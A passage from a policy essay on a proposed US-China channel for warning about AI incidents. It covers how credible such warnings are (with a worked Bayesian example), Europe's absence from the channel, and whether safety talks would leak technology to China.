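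Officials exchanging warnings about AI incidents would need technical knowledge as well as a hotline. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. Its paper *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that existing links between the US and Chinese defence ministries handle military AI, and that the two sides review each incident afterwards. The US-Soviet hotline of 1963 had no such staff, but a leader could explain why aircraft had taken off without help from engineers.

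A warning may also fail because the receiver doesn't believe it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate, and Washington then says it was an accident. An honest government would always send this message, but an attacker would probably send it too, say 80% of the time. Beijing's estimate should fall only to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 26\%.$$

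If the message also told Beijing how to stop the model, and an attacker would reveal that only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 4%. A useful warning therefore contains something the receiver can test and an attacker would want to hide. Warnings would also be more credible if the two sides had already used the channel for small incidents and found each other's reports accurate. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before a crisis begins.

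### Europe outside the channel

The dialogue and the incident channel are between Washington and Beijing, and the European Union has no announced part in either. The AI Act is a partial substitute, because European officials could hear about an incident directly from an American company, but it does not help with models kept off the European market. Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to pass on the other's alerts to the EU.

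In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether talks with the United States were enough for governing AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN process would give Europe a voice, but probably not access to confidential alerts.

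Verification would give Europe more influence than the incident channel does. A limit on training runs would have to cover European data centres, or companies could train there instead. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so its sales records could help inspectors estimate how many chips exist. Harack and colleagues consider placing the shared data centre on neutral ground. A European country could offer to host it, but most are American allies, so Beijing might not regard them as neutral.

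### Whether safety talks leak technology

Some American officials worry that talks about safety will help China catch up. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The worry is strongest where American experts know more than Chinese experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that technical research on frontier AI safety began earlier in the United States than in China, and considers methods of testing for dangerous abilities among the most valuable things the two countries could share. The United States would probably give more than it received at first.

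Test methods can be sensitive too, because detailed questions for checking whether a model can help design a pathogen might also suggest to someone what to ask it. But experts can explain how they run a test without sharing the questions, and Harack and colleagues include keeping test content secret among their recommended practices. The Carnegie Endowment likewise favours limited sharing, and would leave less sensitive subjects to meetings between non-governmental experts.

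Much of what officials might discuss is also not secret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the general measures that relate compute and data to a model's abilities, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. That is plausible for general measures but doesn't apply to a company's unpublished training methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sensibly treats the question area by area. China can in any case learn about American methods through theft and from researchers who change jobs, which probably reveal far more than a few supervised meetings would.

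A related objection is that one side will use the talks mainly to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials present this as a benefit, because talks offer Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, and may respond by sending delegates who know or say little. Neither government will learn much from the talks if both attend only to listen.

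China also has reasons to talk, however. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Each government would therefore benefit from hearing quickly about incidents involving the other's models, even if it learns nothing about how to build those models.

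The danger of leaks is therefore a good reason to limit joint research and close inspection, but a weak reason to refuse an incident channel. A government giving a warning needs to explain what happened, which systems are at risk and how to stop the damage, and it can usually do that without revealing how a company trained its model.
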